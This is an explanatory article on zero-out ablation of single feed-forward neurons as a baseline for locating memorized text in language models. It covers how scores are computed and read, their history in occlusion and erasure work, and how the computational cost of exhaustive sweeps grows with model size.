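# Zero-out ablation of single neurons as a localization baseline, and why it scales poorly in language models

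## What does it mean to locate a behaviour in a language model's neurons?

In language model research, localization is the search for a small set of internal components responsible for a given behaviour. Researchers often search among neurons, the individual hidden units of a model's feed-forward layers. In zero-out ablation, the most literal method, they set one neuron to zero, run the model again, and take the change in the model's error as that neuron's importance. This method makes few assumptions, so it serves as a baseline for faster ones. But it is slow because it needs a separate run for every neuron, and even a mid-sized model has hundreds of thousands. Single-neuron scores also often fail to predict what happens when many neurons are set to zero together.

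### Neurons as terms of a sum

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes their structure in a form that suits the search for neurons. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes its predictions from that total after the last layer.

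The feed-forward block has two steps. It multiplies its input x by a matrix W and applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, which gives a list of activations h. It then multiplies h by a second matrix V:

h = σ(W x)

output = V h = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

The sum on the right is the matrix multiplication written out column by column, where vᵢ is column i of V. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, build their tests of localization on this sum. A neuron, in this sense, is one activation hᵢ together with the output vector vᵢ that it multiplies. The activation changes with every token, while the output vector is part of the trained weights and is the same for every input.

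Removing a neuron deletes one term from the sum that forms the block's output. For example, suppose a block has three neurons with activations 3, 0 and 1 and output vectors (1, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 2). Its output is (3, 2). Removing the first neuron changes the output to (0, 2). Removing only the second leaves it at (3, 2), even though that neuron has by far the longest output vector, because its activation on this input is already zero.

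Real blocks differ from this picture only in details. The number of neurons is typically four times the length of the input vector. Some models also add a constant vector that belongs to no neuron, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes it in the sum. Llama, DeepSeek and many other models use gated blocks, which compute two lists from the input and multiply them entry by entry. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* that the sum has the same form in gated blocks. Each neuron's activation then includes the gate and can be negative.

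A single neuron's contribution to a layer's output may have a meaning of its own. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectures that the weights feeding a neuron match some pattern in the text, and that the neuron's output vector represents the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. On this view, the neuron's activation is a "memory coefficient" that measures how strongly the layer retrieves one stored item.

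Researchers use the word "neuron" in different senses. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies it to any single dimension of any component's output. Evidence supports a narrower sense, which covers only the activations inside the feed-forward block. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that controls whether Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when the units were these activations than when they were entries of the block's output. They propose that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages the model to align its features with individual activations. Nothing comparable ties features to individual entries of the output.

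### Forward pass, loss and backward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. Given a complete text, the model predicts the next token at every position in a single forward pass, using only the tokens up to that position, so a researcher can check all the predictions against the text at once. Error is usually measured by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. The loss is zero only if the model gives the true token a probability of 1 every time.

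A single backward pass starts from the loss and works back through the layers by the chain rule, computing gradients for every neuron at once. A gradient measures how fast the loss would change if a given number inside the model changed slightly. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide How To Scale Your Model, puts the forward pass at two arithmetic operations per parameter per token and the backward pass at four, which gives the common rule that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. This rule comes from training. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) attributes half of the backward computation to gradients for activations and half to gradients for the weights being trained. Scoring neurons doesn't change the weights, so an efficient implementation can skip the weight gradients.

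### A memorized text as the test case

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data almost word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given the book's opening words. Chang and colleagues found 105 memorized sequences in the older and much smaller GPT2-XL, including poems, the MIT software licence, digits of pi and a journalist's email address.

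Such texts suit localization because the behaviour is so definite. A researcher splits the text into a prefix p and a suffix s. If the model, given the prefix, nearly reconstructs the suffix, the text counts as memorized, and the task is to find the neurons responsible. Chang and colleagues measure the strength of the memory by the memorization loss, which is the ordinary loss restricted to the T tokens of the suffix:

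memorization loss = −(1/T) × [log P(s₁ | p) + log P(s₂ | p, s₁) + … + log P(s_T | p, s₁, …, s_T₋₁)]

Suppose the model gives each token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 90%. The memorization loss is then about 0.105, and Cooper and colleagues calculate that the chance of producing the whole suffix is 0.9^50, or roughly 0.5%. If interfering with the model lowered each token's probability to 50%, the loss would rise to 0.69 and the chance of producing the whole suffix would fall almost to zero. So a modest change in the average loss can separate a text that the model recites from one that it does not.

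However, the loss scores each token given the true text up to that point, whereas a model generating on its own must continue from any mistakes it has already made. Hakimi and colleagues found 6,831 passages that OLMo-7B predicted well when given the true text, but the model reproduced only 634 of them when it generated from the prefix alone. Part of that drop reflects a stricter threshold in the second test, but the gap is large enough that a low loss by itself is weak evidence of recitation.

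A localization method takes the model and the text and gives every neuron an attribution score, a number for how important the neuron is to the behaviour. In Chang and colleagues' procedure, the method then returns the top-scoring k per cent of neurons in each layer. They leave out parts such as the token embeddings, the vectors that stand for the input tokens, because the model needs them to produce any text at all.

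### What people want the neurons for

Of the motives for locating a behaviour, deletion is the closest to the running case. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of personal data. Filtering out the data and retraining the model from scratch costs too much, so developers want to remove single items after training, and many of the leading methods first locate parameters and then change them. Copyright law gives developers another reason to want deletion. Courts have ordered the destruction of bootleg DVDs, and Cooper and colleagues argue that courts could also order the destruction of a model that contains an infringing copy. A developer who could remove a single book from the model could offer a much milder remedy.

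Locating a behaviour can also help with editing facts, explaining answers and shrinking models. In 2022, Dai and colleagues found that amplifying the activations of a few "knowledge neurons" made a model more likely to complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", which suggests that one could edit facts by changing those neurons. Arora and colleagues located small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps of a question, such as the step from a city to its state. Sajjad and colleagues list shrinking models by removing less useful neurons as one application.

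Researchers disagree about whether deletion and editing depend on good localization. Hase and colleagues argued in 2023 that success in editing a fact does not correlate with having located it. Boglioni and colleagues, by contrast, trained invented personal data into weights they had chosen in advance, and found that even a simple gradient-based deletion method erased the data thoroughly when applied to those weights. The data then resisted attempts to recover it. Existing deletion methods looked successful from the model's answers but mostly changed other weights, and the data could resurface. The two findings are compatible if current localization methods often identify the wrong locations. But data planted on purpose in a fixed set of weights may be easier to remove than data a model picked up in ordinary training.

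### Active, influential, specific

Locating a behaviour in a neuron can mean that the neuron is active while the model produces the relevant text, that removing it changes what the model produces, or that it is involved in producing that text and nothing else. Each claim needs different evidence, but people often treat a finding about one as if it settled the others.

Activity is the easiest to establish, since a forward pass yields every activation. But a large activation shows only that the neuron contributed a term to the sum. Later layers may not use that term, or other terms may cancel it. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that match a neuron's activations to a concept, which do not show that the model relies on the neuron, from methods such as ablation, which tie the neuron to the model's predictions.

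Showing that neurons influence a behaviour requires intervening on them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model gives "essential" a probability of 75%, but with the six neurons set to zero, the most likely next word is "crucial". The researchers repeated the removal on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the change in predicted probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The median was 4.99, whereas removing six randomly chosen neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

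That result shows that the group is necessary. Shilov and colleagues also tested whether it was sufficient. They kept the six, plus four neurons that matter for a wide range of prompts, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median divergence was only 0.053. Both results are about the group as a whole, and neither implies that any one of the six is indispensable.

Showing that a neuron is specific to one behaviour requires testing the same intervention on other behaviours. A neuron can matter for a memorized poem only because it matters for English in general. In the Llama model, Shilov and colleagues found 17 "always on" neurons that ranked among the most important for more than a fifth of all prompts, so a search for the neurons behind any one text could easily find them. The six "an" neurons look far more specialized. The full group they belong to passed the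 tests of necessity and sufficiency on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". That count leaves out prompts on which the group failed any test, so the neurons could still have weaker effects there.

Hakimi and colleagues argue that setting a neuron's activation to zero can have side effects because the neuron can contribute to several features, and zeroing removes its contribution to all of them. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports an example in GPT-2 using the word "match". Some neurons do not distinguish between the word's senses, and replacing their activations with average values damaged both senses equally. Doing the same to neurons that favour one sense was 5.5 times more targeted.

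The size of the unit also matters. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, located the components behind six tasks in five models. When the units were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, removing the set found for one task hurt that task about as much as removing the set found for another. Sets of single neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied from one example of a task to the next, and the neurons that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's set. A memorized text avoids this variation because it is a single fixed example, but it raises the question of what counts as a different behaviour. Chang and colleagues found that removing the neurons located for one mailing address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. Either the method had picked the wrong neurons or the model stores addresses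 in shared ones, and their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Why a method needs a baseline

Any ranking of several hundred thousand neurons will put some at the top, whether or not those neurons do anything. In 2009 researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found that parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI, in which several widely used methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

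Removing any large set of components reduces a model's capacity, as Li and Subramani note. The simplest safeguard is to compare each located set, as they do, with a random set that has the same number and types of components. A method that does no better than this control has not located the behaviour.

Beating it is a low bar and does not show how many of the right neurons a method has missed. Measuring that requires an independent reference, but nobody knows the true location of naturally memorized text. Boglioni and colleagues warn against using another attribution method as the reference, because the comparison then measures only whether the two methods agree. Methods often disagree. When Li and Subramani ran two current methods on the same tasks, only 16% of the neurons selected by either method were selected by both. Zero-out ablation provides a different kind of reference because it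 directly measures, rather than estimates, the effect of removing one neuron on one text while every other neuron stays in place.

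## How does zero-out ablation score a neuron?

Chang and colleagues included zero-out ablation in their comparison of five localization methods as the brute-force option. For one memorized text, the procedure is:

1. Run the intact model on the whole text, prefix and suffix together, and record the memorization loss.
2. Set the activation h of one neuron to zero.
3. Run the model again on the same text and record the new loss.
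4. Subtract the intact loss from the new one. The difference is the neuron's attribution score.
5. Restore the neuron and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next one, until every neuron in every layer has a score.
6. Sort the neurons of each layer by score and return the top k per cent.

As a formula:

score of neuron i = (memorization loss with hᵢ = 0) − (memorization loss of the intact model)

Step 5 makes the method exhaustive and takes up nearly all of its running time. Step 6 returns few neurons. GPT2-XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, so a k of 0.1 percent selects about six neurons per layer. When Chang and colleagues test a located set by removing it, they leave the bottom layer intact because removals there damage the model's memory of every text. They therefore remove about 300 neurons from GPT2-XL.

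Setting hᵢ to zero also changes the input to later layers, which can change their attention patterns and activations. The score therefore includes every route by which the neuron affects the suffix, including routes through neurons in later layers. Setting hᵢ to zero at every token position has the same effect as replacing the output vector vᵢ with zeros in the model's weights. In that case, the score also measures the effect of a permanent edit that a developer could make.

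### A worked example

Suppose a model has to choose between two tokens, one right and one wrong. It computes a raw number, called a logit, for each. The margin m is the right token's logit minus the wrong token's. The right token has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, or ln(1 + e^−m), so a larger margin means a smaller loss.

Three neurons determine the margin, with no further layers in between. Their activations are 2, 1 and 0.5. Each unit of activation moves the margin by 1 for the first neuron, by −1 for the second and by 2 for the third. The contributions are therefore 2, −1 and 1, which add up to a margin of 2, and the intact loss is ln(1 + e^−2) = 0.127. Removing each neuron in turn gives these results:

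| Neuron removed | Its contribution | Margin left | Probability of right token | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 2 | 88% | 0.127 | |
| first | +2 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | +0.566 |
| second | −1 | 3 | 95% | 0.049 | −0.078 |
| third | +1 | 1 | 73% | 0.313 | +0.186 |

The third neuron has the smallest activation of the three but comes second in the ranking, because each unit of its activation changes the margin so much.

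The scores are not proportional to the contributions. The first neuron contributes twice as much as the third but scores three times as high. The second and third neurons move the margin by equal amounts in opposite directions, yet removing the helpful one changes the loss more than twice as much as removing the harmful one. This happens because the loss is steep when the margin is small and flattens as the margin grows. For the same reason, the scores of two neurons may not add up to the effect of removing both.

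A neuron's score also depends on how confident the model is. If other neurons had raised the intact margin to 6, removing the third neuron would still lower the margin by 1, but its score would be only 0.004. So the scores can rank neurons on one text, but a low score on a firmly memorized text and a high score on a weakly memorized one may reflect the same contribution to the margin.

### What the sign and size of a score mean

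The score is positive when the model predicts the suffix worse without the neuron and negative when it predicts the suffix better, as with the second neuron in the example. The procedure keeps only the top of each layer's ranking, so neurons with negative scores normally drop out.

A neuron's score cannot be lower than minus the intact loss, because the loss after ablation cannot fall below zero. Positive scores have no upper limit. In one of their tests, Chang and colleagues trained a model on a new text until its loss on that text was below 0.05. No neuron in that model can score below −0.05 on that text, however much it lowers the probability of the correct tokens. A small negative score on a well-memorized text therefore does not imply that the neuron has little influence.

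Scores near zero are harder to interpret. The neuron may be inactive throughout the text, or it may be active but unused by later layers. It may also improve predictions for some suffix tokens and worsen them for others, so that the effects cancel in the average. Or later layers may partly compensate for its removal.

Averaging also hides how an effect is spread over the suffix. Suppose the suffix has 48 tokens, the length Chang and colleagues use for the open Pythia language models, and the intact model gives each token a probability of 90%. Removing one neuron lowers a single token's probability to about 8% and leaves the rest unchanged. Removing another lowers every token's probability to about 85.6%. Both removals raise the average loss by 0.05, so the two neurons get the same score. But if the model always outputs its most probable token, the first removal almost certainly interrupts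 the recitation, while the second leaves the output unchanged. Researchers studying recitation can distinguish these cases by recording each token's loss as well as the average.

### Token positions

A neuron has a separate activation at every token position, so in a text of 80 tokens, a researcher could set all 80 activations to zero, only those in the suffix, or only one. Chang and colleagues do not specify which they chose. They define the score using the model's loss after dropping out the neuron, which most naturally means setting all of its activations to zero.

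Other researchers have ablated at different positions, often using units other than neurons. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) removes single features at every position except the first. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. A course page, *Knowledge Neuron Suppression*, shows how to set one neuron to zero only at the position of a missing word that the model must fill in. *PragWorld* (2025), a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about conversations, zeroes a layer's whole feed-forward block at all positions. It contrasts this with earlier work that zeroed ten consecutive layers only at the position of the sentence's subject.

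The choice of which positions to zero can change which neurons score highest. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so a neuron that is active only on the prefix can still affect the suffix. Zeroing a single position, or only the suffix, misses that influence. Since the prefix triggers the recitation of a memorized text, there is a good case for zeroing every position. But this also picks up neurons that are necessary just to process the prefix as English.

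### Loss, accuracy or margin

The memorization loss is one of several possible measures. If the score in the worked example were the drop in the margin, the three neurons would score 2, −1 and 1, which are their contributions. If it were the drop in accuracy, the second and third neurons would score zero, because the right token stays ahead without either of them. Removing the first neuron would produce a tie. On a single prediction, accuracy changes only if removing that one neuron changes the answer.

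Accuracy becomes much more informative over thousands of predictions. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads a text one word at a time. The study set each of the model's 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the model preferred the right verb form in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy". This sentence is difficult because the noun nearest the verb, "car", is singular, while the subject, "boys", is plural.

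Zeroing one unit lowered accuracy from 92% to 48%, about chance, on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and the verb. Zeroing another lowered accuracy from 87% to 54% on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun in between. No other unit consistently had as large an effect on the hard sentences.

The result depended on the test sentences. On sentences from real text, removing the "plural" unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the "singular" unit had no comparable effect. A researcher who tested only these sentences could have missed the "singular" unit. Lakretz and colleagues take this as a reason to use carefully constructed sentences.

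Even when there is only one memorized text to test, someone has to decide where the prefix ends and the suffix begins. For GPT2-XL, Chang and colleagues set that boundary by trial and error so that the model would reproduce the suffix accurately. Moving the boundary changes which tokens enter the loss, which can change the scores.

### Choosing neurons from the ranking

Taking the top k per cent of each layer assumes that every layer holds an equal share of the memory. The alternative is to rank all the neurons in the model together. Chang and colleagues compared the two on models into which they had planted a text by training a random selection of output vectors. For most methods, they found more of the neurons that held the text when they ranked within layers. They explain that the methods give larger scores to neurons in the bottom layers, so a single ranking rarely selects neurons from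 the upper layers.

Zero-out ablation performed about equally well whether neurons were ranked within each layer or across all layers. In the smallest GPT-2 model, with 1% of the output vectors trained and 1% of neurons returned, it found 24.9% of the right neurons when ranking within layers and 24.0% when ranking across them. With only 0.1% trained and returned, ranking across layers did slightly better, at 57.4% against 54.1%. Integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, fell from 20.5% to 10.3% at the 1% setting when the ranking ran across layers. One plausible reason for the difference between the methods is that a zero-out score is a change in the same loss whichever layer the neuron belongs to, so scores from different layers are easier to compare.

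Either ranking returns a fixed number of neurons, even if none of them matters much. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) uses a threshold instead. It counts a unit only if the performance drop from removing it exceeds the average drop across all 1,300 units by more than three standard deviations. This threshold selected two units for sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun between the subject and verb, and four for the reverse pattern.

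If the effects followed a bell curve, about two units in 1,300 would pass such a threshold by chance, so passing it is weak evidence on its own. The near-total loss of the ability to choose the right verb is much stronger evidence. The threshold also needs adjusting for larger models, because under the same assumption more than 400 of GPT2-XL's 307,200 neurons would pass it by chance.

### Origins in occlusion and erasure

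An earlier technique for image classifiers removes parts of the picture instead of parts of the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether a classifier recognizes an object or infers it from the surroundings. They moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's answer changed to "tennis ball" if a nearby ball was still visible.

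Removal is informative because the part of a picture that produces the most activity can differ from the part the classification most depends on. In another of their pictures, which shows a car with writing on it, the strongest feature in the layer they examined responded to the writing, but covering the wheel did more damage to the classification. Chang and colleagues describe zero-out ablation as closely related to this technique of covering parts of a picture, which later became known as occlusion.

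Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, extended the idea to the inside of language-processing networks. They zeroed single entries of the input word vectors and single hidden units, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct label. Their networks had two intermediate layers of 50 units each, so testing every hidden unit required only 100 removals per example.

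Their score differs from the zero-out score only in that they divide the change in loss by the intact model's loss before averaging over examples. For a single text, this doesn't change the ranking of neurons, because it divides every score by the same number. Over many texts, it gives the most weight to those the model already predicts almost perfectly, because their intact loss is close to zero.

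Negative scores are as useful as high ones for some kinds of error analysis. Li and colleagues applied the same measure to whole words in film reviews and looked for words whose removal improved the prediction. One was "bonehead", which misled the classifier in a very positive review that called a film "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

They also found that importance was more evenly spread in the higher layers, where removing any one unit did less harm. With one set of word vectors, a single entry dominated almost every task. When the researchers removed it and retrained the network, another entry became dominant, and when they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop. A high score therefore shows that the trained network relies on a unit, but the task may not require that unit.

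Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used zeroing to test a ranking of units. They trained several models on different data for the same task and ranked each unit by how closely its activity matched that of a unit in another model, on the theory that important units recur across models. Then they set groups of units to zero, starting from the top or the bottom of the ranking. In translation models, removing the top 50 units, or 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Language models showed the same pattern.

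Dalvi and colleagues use the same operation differently, to test a ranking of units. They did not need to know what each unit did alone, and their result supports the ranking as a whole without confirming the place of any one unit. Chang and colleagues use zeroing in both ways, removing neurons one at a time to obtain the zero-out scores and removing whole groups to test the rankings from all five methods.

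### Why it makes a good baseline

Zero-out ablation needs little besides the model and the text. Inspecting a neuron's activations by eye requires a human interpreter, and probing, which trains a classifier to predict some property from the activations, requires labelled data. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues list ablation as requiring neither, though they rate its scalability as only "medium".

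Zero-out ablation also has few settings to choose. Chang and colleagues set aside five memorized texts from each model's collection for tuning. For the two methods that learn a mask over the neurons, they had to choose a learning rate, a number of training rounds and a weight for the penalty that keeps the mask sparse, and one of the two needed further settings. Both methods were sensitive to these choices. For integrated gradients they had to choose a number of steps, and they list no settings for zero-out ablation. A researcher using zero-out ablation must still decide on positions, metric and ranking, but can state those decisions in a sentence and need not search for good values.

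Zero-out ablation uses no gradients, so it works with any measure of the model's output, including accuracy, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. It also requires no training or random starting point, so two researchers who make the same choices should get the same scores, apart from rounding.

The score is a measured effect, so researchers can use single removals or replacements to check the estimates of faster methods. *FlyHack* (2026) replaces 604 connections one at a time in a model of a visual system and treats the measured effects as the ground truth for two gradient-based methods. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compares the predicted effects of removing a feature with the measured effects. The check is only as meaningful as the intervention, and Li and Subramani caution that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral activation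 value.

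## How much computation does it take, and how does the cost grow with the model?

An exhaustive sweep takes one forward pass for the intact model and one more for each neuron. That took little computation for Li and colleagues' 100 hidden units or Lakretz and colleagues' 1,300, but current language models have far more neurons.

### Counting the neurons

The number of neurons is the number of layers times the number of neurons per layer:

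| Model | Parameters | Layers × neurons per layer | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 × 3,072 | 36,864 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28 × 8,960 | 250,880 |
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 48 × 6,400 | 307,200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 32 × 16,384 | 524,288 |

For Pythia-6.9B, both factors are in the published configuration file, *pythia-6.9b-v0 / config.json*. The parameter count alone does not determine the number of neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has more parameters than Pythia-6.9B but an eighth fewer neurons, partly because its feed-forward blocks are gated. A gated neuron has two input weight vectors and one output vector, while a Pythia neuron has one of each, so the same number of parameters makes fewer gated neurons.

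Processing half a million neurons one at a time is feasible if it only has to be done once. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presents explanations that GPT-4 wrote for all 307,200 neurons of GPT2-XL. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* provides 32 text snippets for each of that model's 458,752 neurons, more than 14 million in total. Each collection describes its model in general, so other researchers can reuse it. Zero-out scores apply to one text, so each new text requires another sweep through the neurons.

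### Measured running times

Chang and colleagues timed their five methods on a single text that Pythia-6.9B had memorized, with a 32-token prefix and a 48-token suffix. They used one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card (GPU) with 48 gigabytes of memory. The fastest method, Activations, multiplies the size of each neuron's activation by the length of its output vector. Only Slimming and Hard Concrete learn a mask over the neurons.

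| Method | Time for one text | How many times longer zero-out takes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.3 seconds | 102,000 |
| Slimming | 12 seconds | 2,550 |
| Hard Concrete | 1 minute | 510 |
| Integrated gradients | 43 minutes | 12 |
| Zero-out ablation | 8.5 hours | |

Integrated gradients is much slower than the mask methods because it computes gradients at many points along a path. It still takes only one-twelfth as long as zero-out ablation.

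The GPU completed about 17 ablations a second, or one every 58 milliseconds, but the sweep took 8.5 hours because it required 524,288 ablations. Scoring the neurons on an 80-token text therefore meant processing 42 million tokens.

Chang and colleagues wanted to test each method on 500 memorized texts. Zero-out ablation on Pythia-6.9B would have taken 4,250 GPU-hours, or almost six months on one GPU, so they report no zero-out results for that model. The largest model for which they do report them is Pythia-2.8B, which has 327,680 neurons. If time is proportional to neurons times parameters, ablating each of these neurons in turn for one text takes a little over two hours on the same GPU, and all 500 texts take about 1,100 GPU-hours.

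### How the cost grows with model size

For a standard transformer, the cost of a sweep follows from the model's shape. Let L be the number of layers, and let d, the width, be the length of the vectors in the residual stream. Each layer has 4d neurons. Each neuron has d input weights and an output vector of d numbers, so the feed-forward block has 8d² parameters. The attention block usually adds about 4d². Leaving out the token embeddings, the totals are:

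number of neurons N = 4Ld

number of parameters P ≈ 12Ld² = 3d × N

For Pythia-6.9B, where d is 4,096, the second formula gives 6.4 billion parameters, and the embeddings account for most of the rest. At two operations per parameter per token, the cost for a text of T tokens is:

operations for one sweep ≈ N × 2P × T

On Pythia-6.9B and an 80-token text, one pass takes about 1.1 trillion operations and the sweep about 5.8 × 10¹⁷.

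Sweeping a larger model requires more passes, and each pass takes more computation. The computation per pass grows as the parameter count P, while the growth in the number of neurons depends on how the developer enlarges the model. If only the width d grows, the parameters grow as d² and the neurons as d, so the neuron count grows as P^(1/2) and the computation for the whole sweep grows as P^(3/2). If depth and width grow in proportion, the parameters grow as d³ and the neurons as d², so the neuron count grows as P^(2/3) and the computation for the sweep grows as P^(5/3).

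| What the developer enlarges | Neurons grow as | Sweep grows as | Sweep cost for 10 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width only | P^(1/2) | P^(3/2) | 32 times |
| Width and depth together | P^(2/3) | P^(5/3) | 46 times |
| Depth only | P | P² | 100 times |

A backward pass grows only as P in all three cases, so ten times the parameters means ten times the cost.

Real models follow these rules only roughly. Pythia-6.9B has about 56 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small and 14 times as many neurons, so a sweep over the same number of tokens takes about 790 times as much computation, close to the 810 times predicted by the 5/3 rule. But a sweep of Pythia-6.9B takes only about 8 times as much computation as one of GPT2-XL, while the rule predicts 13 times. Pythia-6.9B has 4.6 times as many parameters as GPT2-XL but only 1.7 times as many neurons, because it has 32 layers and GPT2-XL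 has 48.

Faster hardware speeds up gradient methods too, so ablation remains at a disadvantage. The simplest gradient method estimates the effects of all N neurons with one forward and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation as three forward passes. Measuring those effects by ablating each neuron in turn takes about N/3 times as much computation, or about 175,000 times as much for Pythia-6.9B. This ratio grows with the number of neurons, so the gap is wider for larger models.

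### More prompts, separate positions and pairs

Many behaviours, such as subject–verb agreement, occur across many texts. Finding the neurons behind them requires averaging scores over many sentences, each of which needs its own sweep. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, cite these repeated sweeps as a further reason to use a faster approximation. They study activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on another input instead of with zero, but an exhaustive search with this method also needs one forward pass per component.

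Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses together across ten million prompts. Zeroing each neuron in turn on every prompt would have taken 4.6 trillion forward passes. Instead, they scored the neurons with one forward and one backward pass per prompt, and used ablation only to test the small groups they found.

Scoring each token position separately requires one pass per neuron per position. For an 80-token text on Pythia-6.9B, this raises the number of passes from 524,288 to 42 million, which would take 28 days at the measured speed.

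Kramár and colleagues count each neuron at each position as a separate node. By this count, Chinchilla 70B, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. An exhaustive search would run the whole prompt once for each node, so the model would process about 2.8 trillion tokens, twice the 1.4 trillion DeepMind trained it on. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as a forward pass, so scoring every neuron at every position of one prompt would take about two-thirds as much computation as training the model did.

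Chinchilla has about 2.6 million neurons if each is counted once rather than once per position. A sweep over an 80-token text would take about 51 times as much computation as on Pythia-6.9B, or roughly 430 hours at the speed of Chang and colleagues' card. That is a lot of computation for one text, but a large laboratory could do it. The exact method becomes infeasible when a large model is combined with many positions or many prompts.

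All these sweeps remove only one neuron at a time. Pythia-6.9B has 137 billion pairs of neurons, and testing every pair on one text at 17 ablations a second would take about 250 years.

### What engineering can save

Several techniques make an exact sweep faster, and batching is the most effective in practice. When a GPU runs one short text through a large model, it spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. If it processes many copies of the text together, with a different neuron zeroed for each copy, it can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them.

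The single forward pass for Activations took 0.3 seconds, while each ablation in the batched sweep took 0.058 seconds. Batching may have made each pass about five times faster, although fixed overheads probably account for part of the 0.3 seconds. The 8.5 hours already include this speedup, because Chang and colleagues batched their ablations until the GPU was 99% in use. Larger batches would save little more time, since batching doesn't reduce the number of operations.

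Researchers can reduce the computation by reusing results from the intact model. Zeroing a neuron in layer 20 changes nothing in layers 1 to 19, so they can run the intact model once, store the residual stream at every layer, and begin each ablated run at the layer that contains the neuron. They don't have to rerun that layer's feed-forward block either, because subtracting the neuron's contribution from the stored output gives the same result as zeroing it.

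For Pythia-6.9B and 80 tokens, the stored vectors take about 21 megabytes at two bytes per number, so storage is not an obstacle. Ablating a neuron in the first layer still requires almost a full pass, while ablating one in the last layer requires almost no computation, so reusing the vectors saves about half the computation on average. If the 8.5 hours do not already include this saving, the sweep could take a little over four hours. The fraction saved is the same at every model size, so the growth rates in the table do not change.

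Caching the prefix can reduce computation, but only if the researcher zeroes the neuron on the suffix alone. When a language model generates text, it normally stores its attention blocks' results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Every ablated run can then reuse the stored results for the prefix. In Chang and colleagues' texts, this would leave 48 of the 80 tokens to process, a 40% reduction. If the researcher also zeroes the neuron on the prefix, the stored results for later layers are wrong and the model has to process the prefix again. The faster method therefore gives a different score from zeroing the neuron on every token.

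Caching saves more when the sweep zeroes each neuron at one position at a time. Zeroing a neuron at the 60th token cannot affect the first 59, because each token's calculation uses only the tokens up to that point. On average, about half the positions need no new calculation, and restarting from the ablated layer halves the remaining work. Neither shortcut changes the results. Together they would cut the search on Chinchilla from two-thirds of the training computation to about a sixth, which is still far too much for one prompt.

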